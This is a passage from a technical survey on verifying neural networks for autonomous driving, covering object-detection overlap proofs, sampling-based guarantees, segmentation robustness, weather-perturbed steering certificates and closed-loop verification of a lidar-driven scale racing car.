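Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. A common threshold for counting a detection as correct is 0.5, which allows large errors. For example, a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m ahead is 50 pixels tall in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the detector returns a box with the same centre but only 71% of the height and width, the IoU is still 0.5. A system that estimates distance from box height would then place the car at 42 m instead of 30 m.

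Intersection over union (IoU) is awkward to verify because its numerator and denominator depend on the same box edges. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10, and the predicted box has the same top and bottom edges. Bound propagation has shown that the predicted left edge $l$ is between 0 and 2 and the right edge $r$ is between 10 and 12. If we bound the parts separately, the shared width is at least 8 and the predicted width is at most 12, so the total covered is at most $12 + 10 - 8 = 14$ and the IoU is at least $8/14 \approx 0.57$. But no single box has both that shared width and that predicted width. For these ranges, the boxes always overlap and the true box starts at or to the left of the predicted one, so the total covered is $r$. The IoU is $(10 - l)/r$, and its smallest value is $8/12 \approx 0.67$. If the specification requires an IoU of at least 0.6, bounding the parts separately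 fails to prove the property even though it holds.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for verifying the overlap. A 2024 method by Cohen and others propagates bounds through the network to certify the overlap, and one by Elboher and others writes the overlap calculation into the network so that existing verifiers can handle it. Both give full proofs but, according to the paper, work only on small or simplified detectors and leave out the step that follows the network.

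One VNN-COMP benchmark checks distance estimates, which a planner needs. Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak at Stony Brook University combined a network that generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance with a second network that estimates the distance from the image. For a given range of requested distances, the estimate must stay within a slightly wider range. The combined network has only five free inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 instances and refuted 12. Because the two networks were trained together, a proof shows that they agree with each other, but not that the estimates are right for photographs from a real camera.

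### Removing duplicate boxes

A YOLO network usually places several boxes around the same object. An algorithm called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It first discards all boxes below a confidence threshold. It then keeps the most confident remaining box, deletes any others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats these two steps until it has kept or deleted every box.

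The competition's YOLO property applies to the network's raw output, before this step, so it can hold even when the planner receives no correct detection of the object. For example, suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10, and the network predicts box A from 2 to 12 and box B from 5 to 15, both with the right class. All three boxes have the same height. A overlaps the true box with an IoU of 0.67 and B with 0.33, and the two predictions overlap each other with 0.54. The thresholds for a correct detection and for deleting a duplicate are both 0.5. On the clean image, A has a confidence of 0.80 and B has 0.78, so the program keeps A and deletes B, and the detection is correct. If a slight change to the image lowers A to 0.79 and raises B to 0.80, the program keeps B and deletes A. The property still holds because the raw output contains A with a confidence of 0.79, but the final output contains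 only B, which overlaps the true box too little to count as a correct detection.

This is hard to verify because the result depends on the order of the confidences. If the ranges of two scores overlap, either box could score higher, and the verifier has to consider both outcomes. The reduced YOLO has 845 boxes and therefore 356,590 pairs. Most pairs can be ruled out because the boxes' confidence is too low or they are far apart, but the boxes around one object are close together and have similar scores, so those pairs still have to be checked.

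Scale is the other barrier. Liu and colleagues work with YOLO networks that take 640 × 640 pixel images, which contain 151 times as many input values as the reduced version takes. They estimate that even basic bound propagation on one of these networks may need more than 5,000 GB of memory, while the graphics cards in the competition have at most 24 GB.

### Guarantees from sampling

Liu and colleagues address both problems by giving up certainty. They keep the original detector and the duplicate removal, and prove with confidence at least $1-\beta$ that the detector finds the object in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the perturbed images. "Finds" means that the final output contains a box of the right class with enough overlap. This kind of guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC).

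They start by running the detector on a batch of randomly perturbed images and recording, for each output number, how far it strays from its value on the clean image. Then they run a fresh batch and look for the smallest factor by which they must stretch all these ranges to cover the new results as well. If one confidence score moved by up to 0.04 in the first batch and by 0.05 in the second, the factor has to be at least 1.25. The same factor applies to every output, so a single erratic box loosens the ranges of all the others. In return, the second batch has only one unknown to determine, and its required size is modest:

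$$N \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha} + 2 + \frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.001$ this gives about 2,440 images. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network, so the method can handle detectors that exact tools can't. But a smaller $\alpha$ requires many more images. For $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, checking one object in one photograph takes about 43 million images, or five days at 100 images a second.

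The method then applies ordinary verification to the ranges. An optimisation solver checks whether some box always has the right class, sufficient confidence and enough overlap with the true box. It also checks every other box that could delete it. If all of those boxes also overlap the true box well enough, the object is still detected whichever box is kept. In the example with A and B, box A fails this check because B could delete it and is badly placed. This step is sound, so the only uncertainty comes from the sampled ranges.

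The check may fail because the ranges contain combinations of outputs that the network never produces. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate, again by sampling, how close the network's real outputs come to the combination that caused the failure. If the outputs stay far from it, the method removes that region and repeats the check. If they come close, or if the method reaches its limit on attempts, it reports "unsafe". This verdict is weaker than a counterexample from an exact verifier because it doesn't include an image that can be run through the detector.

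A simpler test gives the same kind of guarantee, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using 688 images instead of 2,440. It runs the complete detector on $n$ random perturbed images and checks whether the detector finds the object every time. This is Kalra and Paddock's calculation with images in place of miles, so $n$ successes in a row support the claim once $(1-\alpha)^n \le \beta$. Liu and colleagues report that their method needs far fewer samples than existing ones and gives tighter overlap bounds, but the simpler test is hard to improve on for a single yes-or-no property. Their ranges are more useful when an engineer has many properties to check, because one set of ranges can serve for every object in the image and every overlap threshold, and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ then cover all of the resulting claims together.

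Random sampling misses the worst case. Suppose a box's confidence depends equally on all $d$ input numbers, and each may change by up to $\epsilon$. If all of them change in the most harmful direction, the confidence falls by $d\epsilon$ times some constant. If they change independently and uniformly at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect (one standard deviation) is only $\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$ times the same constant. The worst case is thus $\sqrt{3d}$ standard deviations away, which is 156 for the 52 × 52 image and 1,920 for the 640 × 640 one. No feasible number of random samples comes close to either. Real networks are less uniform, but this gap is why a detector can pass millions of random tests and still fail against an attacker.

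So the guarantee suits sensor noise, which is random and roughly independent from pixel to pixel. It fits mud, fog or a sticker badly if the samples are random pixel changes, but the mathematics also allows an engineer to sample patch positions or fog densities. With 3,844 patch positions and $\alpha = 0.01$, the guarantee would allow the detector to miss the sign at up to 38 of them. Testing all 3,844 positions would find every miss and is still a small job.

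### Segmentation on handwritten digits

The Carvana segmentation benchmark contains two versions of U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to summarise its content and then expands it to label the pixels. The network only has to separate one car from its background, so the task has little in common with segmenting a road scene. None of the 30 benchmarks of 2026 covers segmentation.

*Benchmark*, a study by Pal, Lee and Johnson at Vanderbilt University, started from even simpler images. It illustrates segmentation with a street scene but verifies networks that label handwritten digits. Pal and colleagues chose digits because they are isolated and uncluttered, and the correct label of every pixel is known, none of which is typical of images from a car. Images in the MNIST dataset have a single digit in 28 × 28 pixels, while those in M2NIST have up to three digits in 64 × 84 pixels. The study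 provides three networks for MNIST and five for M2NIST. Five of the eight come from earlier work, and three are newly trained.

All eight networks label between 96.6% and 98.0% of pixels correctly. Their average IoU, which compares the predicted area of each class with the true one, ranges from 0.62 to 0.87. The two measures differ because most pixels are background, and a network can label those correctly while segmenting the digits poorly.

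The perturbation darkens bright pixels, those above 150 on the scale from 0 to 255, by at most one level. Pal and colleagues then compute which labels each output pixel could take. Their method, which uses the tool NNV, overestimates the set of possible outputs, so each pixel ends up as robust, not robust or unknown. They summarise the result in three measures:

- the robustness value, which is the share of pixels that certainly keep their correct label
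- the robustness sensitivity, which is the number of pixels that are not robust or unknown, divided by the number of attacked pixels
- the robust IoU, which is the IoU between the correct and the verified labels, averaged over the classes.

The worked example is a 4 × 4 image in which three pixels belong to the digit 1 and the other 13 to the background. An attack on two pixels makes the network label two background pixels as 7. The robustness value is 14/16 = 0.875 and the sensitivity is 2/2 = 1. For the robust IoU, the digit 1 scores 1, the background scores 11/13, and the class 7, which isn't in the image, scores 0, for an average of 0.615. The example specification requires a robustness value of at least 0.9 and a robust IoU of at least 0.8, so this network would fail both.

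The measured results are much better. Pal and colleagues attacked between one and five pixels in each of 100 MNIST images. Averaged over the images, more than 99.98% of pixels stayed robust for all three networks, and the robust IoU stayed above 0.97. Both figures fell as the number of attacked pixels rose.

These perturbation sets are very small. Five pixels that can each stay the same or darken by one level allow only 32 different digital images, so running the network on all 32 would check every image in these sets that a camera can store. The analysis also covers fractional brightness values, which stored images don't contain. The study is best read as a demonstration of how to write down a segmentation property and compute it, which was its stated purpose, and its numerical results don't apply to road scenes.

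The measures need more thought before anyone applies them to driving. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.6 m wide, 50 m away from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, fills about 34 × 12 = 408 pixels, or 0.02% of a 1920 × 1080 image. A network could lose the pedestrian completely and still have a robustness value of 99.98%. Averaging the IoU over classes helps if this is the only pedestrian in view, because the pedestrian class then has an IoU of 0. But if a second pedestrian close to the camera fills 40,000 pixels, losing the distant one lowers the class's IoU by only about 0.01.

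A property tied to individual objects would avoid this. It could require that at least half of each pedestrian's pixels keep the label "pedestrian" under every permitted change. Pal and colleagues' analysis already gives a result for each pixel, so checking the property would only require counting the robust pixels inside each pedestrian's outline.

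## Steering and path-prediction networks under realistic image changes

Verifying a network that turns camera images into steering requires properties about whole scenes, such as that the network never steers left when the road bends sharply to the right. "Steers left" is easy to express as a limit on the output, but nobody can write "the road bends sharply to the right" as conditions on pixel values, so there is no input set for the verifier to check. Researchers have tried to get around this by describing the scene in terms of the network's internal activations, by using a second network to generate images, and by rendering the same view in different weather.

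### Audi's path network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network that Audi developed to predict a path from camera images. The network outputs the car's next waypoint and its orientation there, and serves as a hot standby, a backup that runs alongside the main system. Networks of this kind can have millions of neurons and take images with millions of pixels. The simplest input set for verification lets every pixel take any value, but according to Cheng and colleagues this always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

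They therefore cut the network at a layer close to the output and verified only the layers after the cut. Let $n$ be the list of neuron values at that layer. The image affects the output only through $n$, so if no possible $n$ leads to a bad output, no image does. The verifier then analyses only a few layers and needs no description of the images, but it must be given the values of $n$ that correspond to a road that bends right and the values that can occur at all.

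For the bend, people label a set of images by whether the road in them bends right, and the researchers train a small classifier $h$ to predict that label from $n$. For the possible values, they run all the training images through the network and record the range of each neuron, which gives a set $S$. The verifier then searches for a list of values $n$ with

$$n \in S, \qquad h(n) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{output}(n) \text{ in the forbidden range.}$$

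Using a separate range for each neuron often made $S$ too large, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded how far neighbouring neurons differ. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, and the steering depends on their difference. The separate ranges allow any difference between −1 and 1. Recording the difference narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1, which may be enough for a proof.

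With this method they proved that the network can't suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on there, and they suspect a flaw in the network itself. The method can't confirm this, because its counterexamples are lists of neuron values that may not correspond to any image.

For some scene properties, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the classifier $h$ did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network with such a small output discards information it doesn't need before the last layers. If the network wrongly ignores a car in the next lane, the late layers contain no trace of that car, so an engineer can't state the property that the network violates.

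The guarantee also depends on things outside the proof, including a monitor in the car and the classifier $h$. The monitor has to check for every image that the neuron values lie in $S$ and raise a warning if they don't. If $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and $h$ misses it, the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$, provided that the training images $h$ missed are safe. This probability is taken over all images, so the guarantee can be weaker for images with a bend. If 2% of images show a sharp right bend and $h$ misses one in ten of those, then $\gamma$ is 0.2% and the guarantee holds for 99.8% of all images, but for only 90% of the images with a bend.

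The last is the training data, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a toolkit that measures how varied such data is. Three kinds of weather, day or night, two lanes, three road curvatures and a wet or dry surface make 72 combinations, and the paper's six example photographs from the A9 cover six of them. Because the number of combinations grows quickly as categories are added, the toolkit can instead check whether the data covers every pair of conditions. The six photographs cover 32 of the 57 pairs. Audi used a proprietary version on a highway system that drives itself but in which a person must take over on request.

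The toolkit's own verification example uses a network that picks which car to follow from a list of up to ten detected vehicles. The property to verify is that the network never picks an empty slot. Another network has already turned the image into this list, so the example avoids images, and the property's input and output conditions are simple conditions on numbers.

### Images drawn by a second network

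Images can also be described with a generative model. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones, while the generator is trained to prevent this. The conditional version (cGAN) also takes an input specifying what the image should show. The competition's distance-to-vehicle benchmark uses a cGAN whose generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and whose discriminator also estimates the distance. The verifier receives the two networks joined in sequence, so the pixels are intermediate values and nobody has to write conditions for them.

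An instance might cover requested distances from 19 to 21 m and require estimates between 18.5 and 21.5 m. Ladner and colleagues list eight networks for the benchmark, some convolutional and some with vision transformers. The networks generate images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels and have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The two best tools of 2026 left only one of the 21 instances unsolved. SobolBox reported a proof for that instance, but the proof deserves little trust because the organisers penalised two of the tool's other answers and it finished with −110 points.

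The 12 refutations out of 21 may come from errors in the image generator rather than in the distance estimator. If the generator is asked for a car at 20 m but draws it as it would look at 23 m, an estimate of 23 m is correct for that image but still violates the property. Finding out which network was wrong would require measuring the car in an image only 32 or 64 pixels wide.

Arjomandbigdeli and Bak used the same construction for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Two of the four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, 59 of them with proofs, so the tools can handle input sets of this kind, at least for a network of about 200,000 parameters.

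Knowing what the set contains is a harder problem. The numbers for the surroundings have no fixed meaning, so an engineer can't translate "fog with at least 100 m of visibility" into a range for them. If the generator's training images included no fog, the set probably contains no fog.

### The same road in four kinds of weather

Ghalan and colleagues used the blend from the opening fog example for three conditions. At each camera position (pose) along a road in CARLA, they paired the clear view with a rendering of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun. The strength $s$ runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for the full condition, and only the images at these two values are exact renderings.

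They first tried three other approaches. A standard formula for fog reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well ($R^2 = 0.848$), but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. A public dataset pairs real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but they come from separate drives, so the viewpoint changes along with the weather. Rain contains random movement that a blend of two images can't represent.

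The study covers two simulated roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained a larger teacher network to imitate a simple path-following controller. Whenever the teacher strayed from the lane, they added the controller's correction to the training data. They then trained two smaller student networks to imitate the teacher, one in clear weather only and the other in all four conditions. The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial students, which needed a larger image to drive well, have 50,944 and 101,888.

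### From lane width to a steering limit

Ghalan and colleagues derived the formula for sideways drift in the opening example from the bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel in the middle. A car with wheelbase $L$, speed $v$ and a small steering angle $\delta$ turns at a rate of about $v\delta/L$. If the steering is off by a constant $\Delta\delta$, the car's heading after $t$ seconds is off by $v\,\Delta\delta\,t/L$. It then moves sideways at $v$ times that angle, so after $T$ seconds it has drifted by

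$$y(T) = \int_0^T \frac{v^2\,\Delta\delta}{L}\,t\,dt = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

With $T = 1.85$ seconds and a margin of 0.668 m on each side of a centred car, the tolerance is 0.0120, or 0.84 degrees. After 1.85 seconds, a car with that error points 4.6 degrees away from the lane direction, is moving sideways at 0.72 m/s and has just used up its margin.

The obvious next step would be to apply this limit to every frame. When Ghalan and colleagues tried a criterion based on the worst single frame, it rejected policies (their word for the trained networks) that drove without trouble, and it ranked two test cases in the wrong order. They decided to average the deviations along the whole route instead. Write $\Delta_p(s_p)$ for the difference between the steering at pose $p$ with disturbance strength $s_p$ and the steering at the same pose in clear weather. A policy receives a certificate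 if

$$\max_{s_1, \dots, s_P} \left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \Delta_p(s_p)\right| \le 0.0120.$$

The strength can differ from pose to pose, so the set includes fog that thickens and thins along the road. To compute the maximum, the verifier splits the range of $s$ at each pose into 16 pieces and uses bound propagation to limit the steering on each piece. With only four pieces, the bound for one test case was 1.07 times the tolerance. A test case takes a few minutes on a graphics card.

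Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of the arterial's 133 poses would make $10^{133}$ combinations. The criterion sums over the poses and each pose has its own strength, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each pose. Finding it takes only 1,330 runs of the network. They are therefore right that the combinations are impossible to drive, but wrong that they are impossible to sample. The verifier adds coverage of the strengths between those ten.

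### Sixteen test cases

Each of the four students drove three laps in each of the four conditions. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre if it stayed in its lane, followed by the verifier's verdict.

| Student | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear weather | 0.28 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
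| Highway, trained on all four | 0.12 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear weather | 0.42 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, trained on all four | 0.40 m, certified | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

Ghalan and colleagues acknowledge that the four certificates for clear weather are vacuous. Each one compares clear-weather steering with itself, so the deviation is always zero. A network whose steering did not depend on the camera image would get the same certificate for clear weather, fog and night.

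In the other twelve cases, the verdict matches the driving ten times, and no policy that left its lane received a certificate. All six highway verdicts match, including, surprisingly, one that correctly cleared a policy for fog even though the policy had never seen fog in training. But Ghalan and colleagues chose $T$ based on when cars began to leave the lane on this same highway. The arterial, where they reused the value, is a fairer test, and the verdict matches there in four of six cases.

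Both mismatches involve one policy, the arterial student trained on all four conditions. It stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed certification for both. No single strength of fog or darkness pushes its average deviation over the tolerance, but if the strength can vary from pose to pose, the average reaches 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. The network actually produces these deviations on those images, so a better verifier couldn't have issued the certificates. The laps covered a much smaller set of conditions because they used one strength for the entire road.

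It is unclear how much these refusals matter in practice. Fog and street lighting do vary along a road, but the worst pattern can jump between clear and dense fog every 14 m. A fairer set would limit how much the strength can change between neighbouring poses. A standard shortest-path type of calculation could find the worst sequence that obeys this limit, using only the existing 16 pieces per pose.

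There is other evidence that the refusal in fog reflected a real weakness. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more versions of the arterial student and tested them against a stricter driving standard. None passed, and every version that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher used 70 to 77% of its margin in fog. There is no comparable evidence for the refusal at night, when the policy stayed closer to the lane centre than in any other condition.

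The certificate for low sun is more worrying than the refusals. The car strayed 0.67 m, the largest offset of any test case that passed, and used its entire 0.668 m margin. The tolerance calculation assumes a centred car and reserves all 0.668 m for weather effects, but this policy already strayed by up to 0.40 m in clear weather. If both errors occurred in the same place, only 0.27 m would be left for the weather, and the tolerance would fall to 0.0049.

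### Failures at intermediate strengths

The study's main finding concerns the arterial student trained only on clear weather. At full strength, its average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified it for both. But its deviation was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. Because this policy left its lane on every attempted lap in both conditions, Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

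That conclusion doesn't follow, because the failed laps took place at full strength, and an error at 41% fog can't explain why a car left its lane in 100% fog. The averaged deviation was within the tolerance in the conditions where the car failed. The same seems to be true of the highway student trained on clear weather and driven in low sun, which left its lane although the deviation didn't exceed the tolerance at any single strength. If so, this happened in three of the five failures in the table. The verifier was right to refuse a certificate in these cases, but it did so because of conditions in which nobody had driven the car.

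Averaging is a likely reason. The tolerance assumes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average on the arterial covers 133 poses spaced 1.6 seconds apart, or about three and a half minutes of driving. Suppose the steering is off by ten times the tolerance at five poses in a row, perhaps because of a tight corner. The car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds, yet these poses would add only $10 \times 5/133 = 0.38$ times the tolerance to the average. Errors to the left on one part of the road can also cancel errors to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues defend the average by correctly noting that a spike which reverses within a few frames hardly moves the car, but this only justifies averaging over a few frames. A moving average over about two seconds would still smooth out such spikes and would also detect sustained errors at a corner. It would require an image pair at every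 control step instead of every eighth, which would take about eight times the computation.

Another possible reason is that the verifier only analyses images from the recorded poses. Once a car drifts, its camera captures the road from positions outside that set, where the network may make further errors.

### The fitted reaction time and the blended fog

The tolerance depends on the square of $T$. Ghalan and colleagues report that no highway verdict changes across a range of $T$ whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. This range includes 1.5 seconds, roughly the time drivers need to react to a surprise. The arterial results are more sensitive, because setting $T = 1.5$ seconds reduces the ratio of every deviation to the tolerance to 66% of its earlier value. For the clear-trained student, the largest deviation at any single strength of fog falls from 1.01 to 0.66 times the tolerance,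 while the largest in low sun falls from 1.87 to 1.23 and remains outside the limit. For the student trained on all four conditions, the deviations for the patterns that prevented certification fall to 0.78 and 0.80. So of the two failures at intermediate strengths, only the one in low sun remains after this modest change in $T$, which has no firm value.

The blended images also differ from real intermediate conditions. In fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance, so halving the fog's density takes the square root of that share. Suppose full fog lets through 81% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 4% from a distant one. At half the density, the shares would be 90% and 20%. A half-and-half blend gives 90.5% and 52%, so it shows the distant marking more than twice as clearly as real thin fog would. No other value of $s$ matches both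 markings. The difference may be smaller in the study because the students see only a cropped view of the road. Blending also misrepresents low sun, because it darkens the whole road evenly, whereas the edge of a real shadow moves across the road as the sun sinks.

It is therefore unclear which weather, if any, corresponds to 41% fog or 60% low sun. Ghalan and colleagues rejected the fog formula because the network steered differently on its fog-like images than it did in fog. It would be worth running the same test on the middle of the blend, by rendering fog of intermediate density and comparing the network's steering on the rendered and blended images. They plan to test the predicted failures by driving in future work.

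### How much larger are real driving models?

The largest verified student has 101,888 ReLUs, only about 5% fewer than the teacher's roughly 107,000, so depth may be a bigger obstacle than size. The teacher has nine layers and the students have five, and Ghalan and colleagues found that adding depth at the same number of ReLUs made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider. The teacher follows the design of PilotNet, a steering network with about 250,000 parameters that NVIDIA published in 2016.

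These networks are tiny by current standards. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, about 40,000 times as many as the teacher. Its input includes views from several cameras, encoded at 164,000 to 197,000 pixels. Even a single colour image of that size contains about half a million numbers, compared with 7,056 in the smallest student's input. The model predicts 64 waypoints for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, for example that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking.

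Such a model is hard to verify both because of its size and because it generates the words of its explanation one at a time and partly at random. Each word choice is a jump of the kind that makes binarized networks hard to bound, and a verifier would have to cover every explanation the model could generate within the perturbation set. Sampling is also slow, because one run takes 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. The 688 runs needed to show with 99.9% confidence that a property holds for 99% of the disturbed images would take between one and a half and three hours for a single scene.

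Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore tested the model on 1,996 driving scenes with eight disturbances. Two of these were fog, tested only at visibilities of about 500 m and 100 m. They created the fog with the kind of formula that Ghalan and colleagues had abandoned, although a network of this size may react to it differently.

In dense fog, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 m. But in 47% of the scenes, the predicted path differed by more than 5 m from the path predicted for the clear image. The 5 m figure combines the changes at all 64 waypoints, so a change of that size spread evenly would be about 0.6 m per waypoint, nearly the Tesla's whole margin in its lane.

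Across all eight disturbances, the path moved by 21.8 m on average when the model's explanation changed and by 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same, so a changed explanation was a useful warning sign. For this reason, Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a car could monitor its explanations. Audi's monitor could compare each image with ranges recorded in advance. But a car in fog has no clear image of the same scene, so it has no original explanation to compare with the new one.

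## Learned controllers verified together with the vehicle's motion

Ghalan and colleagues' certificates cover only images from recorded camera positions, so they no longer apply once a steering error moves the car away from those positions. Closed-loop verification removes this restriction by tracking the car's movement along with the network's output, but it needs a mathematical model of what the sensor would measure at any position. Such models exist for lidar in a plain hallway and for the measured distance to a car ahead, but they are much harder to write for camera images.

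### Two steps behind a slower car

Suppose a car approaches a slower one that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap $d$ in metres and the closing speed $c$ in metres per second. A sensor measures the gap to within half a metre. Once a second, a tiny network turns the reading $m$ into a braking command $b = \text{ReLU}(4 - 0.1m)$ in m/s², which the car holds until the next reading. One second later the state is

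$$c' = c - b, \qquad d' = d - c + \frac{b}{2}.$$

At the start, the gap is between 30 and 32 m and the closing speed is between 4 and 5 m/s, so the sensor can return anything from 29.5 to 32.5 m. For these readings, the network brakes at 0.75 to 1.05 m/s². The equations of motion then give the ranges of the gap and closing speed after one second, and the second round repeats the calculation from those ranges.

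| | Start | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 30 to 32 m | 25.4 to 28.5 m | 21.7 to 26.3 m |
| Closing speed | 4 to 5 m/s | 2.95 to 4.25 m/s | 1.4 to 3.2 m/s |
| Possible sensor readings | 29.5 to 32.5 m | 24.9 to 29.0 m | |
| Braking until the next reading | 0.75 to 1.05 m/s² | 1.10 to 1.51 m/s² | |

If the property is that the gap stays above 20 m for two seconds, the table proves it. The closing speed never reaches zero, so the gap shrinks throughout and is smallest at the end.

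These ranges are wider than necessary. The lower limit of 25.4 m combines the shortest gap with the weakest braking, although the network brakes hardest when the gap is short. This example is simple enough to solve exactly, and the true gap after two seconds lies between 22.1 and 25.9 m. That range is 3.8 m wide, while the calculated one is 4.7 m wide. The excess grows because every round starts from a set that is already too large. After five seconds, the calculated range is 12.9 m wide and the true range is 4.8 m wide.

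Verification tools limit this growth by recording how the quantities depend on each other. A Taylor model, for example, describes each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error interval. Tools can also split the starting set into small pieces, as in branch and bound, but this takes more computation.

### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, applied this kind of analysis to the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, and then drove the real car with the same networks. The car runs at constant throttle, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. A network sets the steering ten times a second from lidar distances alone. The researchers used the bicycle model to describe the car's motion.

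The lidar model assumes that every ray travels straight to the first wall and returns the distance. If the wall is $w$ metres away and the ray is at an angle $\varphi$ to the shortest line to the wall, the reading is $w/\cos\varphi$. For a wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 80 degrees gives 4.32 m, and turning the car by one degree can raise this to 4.79 m. A small uncertainty in the car's heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty in some readings. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the analysis has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

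Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to train twelve controllers that use 21 rays. Each controller has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The reward added points for every step without a crash and subtracted a few for strong steering outside the bends, partly because smoother controllers are easier to verify. The team trained six controllers with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a more stable variant.

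The property covers seven seconds of driving, or 70 rounds of the loop. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway, turns right at a corner and must never come within 0.3 m of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues checked it with their tool Verisig, because they could not express the lidar model in the other available tools.

Verisig proved the property for ten of the twelve controllers. For seven of them, dividing the starting strip into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm was enough, while the other three needed 100 pieces of 0.2 cm. The longest proof took about 465 hours of processor time in total, although the pieces can be verified in parallel. Analyzing the network took only 8 to 20% of the time, so most of it was spent on the lidar and the car's movement.

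An ordinary lidar scan has 1,081 rays. Ivanov and colleagues put the tool's limit at around 40, which is slightly generous. They could largely verify only one 41-ray controller, and even then they stopped two of the 100 pieces after 24 hours without a result. Verification did not finish for a larger 41-ray controller or for either of the 61-ray controllers.

A missing proof may also be due more to the verification tool than to the controller. In the 2019 preprint of Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues' *Case Study*, seven of the twelve controllers had a proof. The published version added proofs for three more, apparently with the networks unchanged.

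### Reflected rays

Ivanov and colleagues then had each controller drive the physical car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unaltered. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with the surfaces covered, but in only 72 of 120 runs in the unaltered hallway.

The assumption that every lidar ray returns the distance to the nearest wall did not hold. When a shiny surface reflects a ray away from the car, the lidar registers no obstacle in that direction, and the controller treats it as open space. Some rays failed even in the covered hallway, and at least one crash there followed a faulty scan.

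The lidar model also ignores ordinary measurement errors, so the proofs don't allow for any. Ivanov and colleagues found that slightly more than 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 cm of the model's prediction. If the errors were independent, about 11% of scans would have all 21 rays that close, since $0.9^{21} \approx 0.11$. The real figure is probably higher, because the larger errors seem to come from misjudging the car's heading, which affects many rays at once.

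Grouping the runs by how hard the controller was to verify gives the following results.

| Verification | Controllers | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the covered hallway, the two controllers without a proof had 19 safe runs out of 20, and the ten with a proof had 90 out of 100. These results don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion from them that verification correlates strongly with safe driving. All twelve controllers had trained on the same lidar model, and a simpler explanation is that the model was accurate enough in this hallway for all of them to work.

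In the unchanged hallway, the controllers that were easiest to verify drove better. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a controller which needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to its inputs. However, all six TD3 controllers are in the first row, so the training algorithm could explain the difference just as well. The pattern disappears among the DDPG controllers alone, where the one in the first row was safe in 20% of its runs, compared with 40% for those in each of the other rows. One verified controller hit a wall in all ten runs.

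Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation. With five random rays missing around the corner, four of the controllers stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car, the same four were safe in zero, four, nine and nine of ten runs. Ivanov and colleagues also tried to train a controller to cope with such faults, but the algorithms they used did not produce one.

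### Adding the faults to the sensor model

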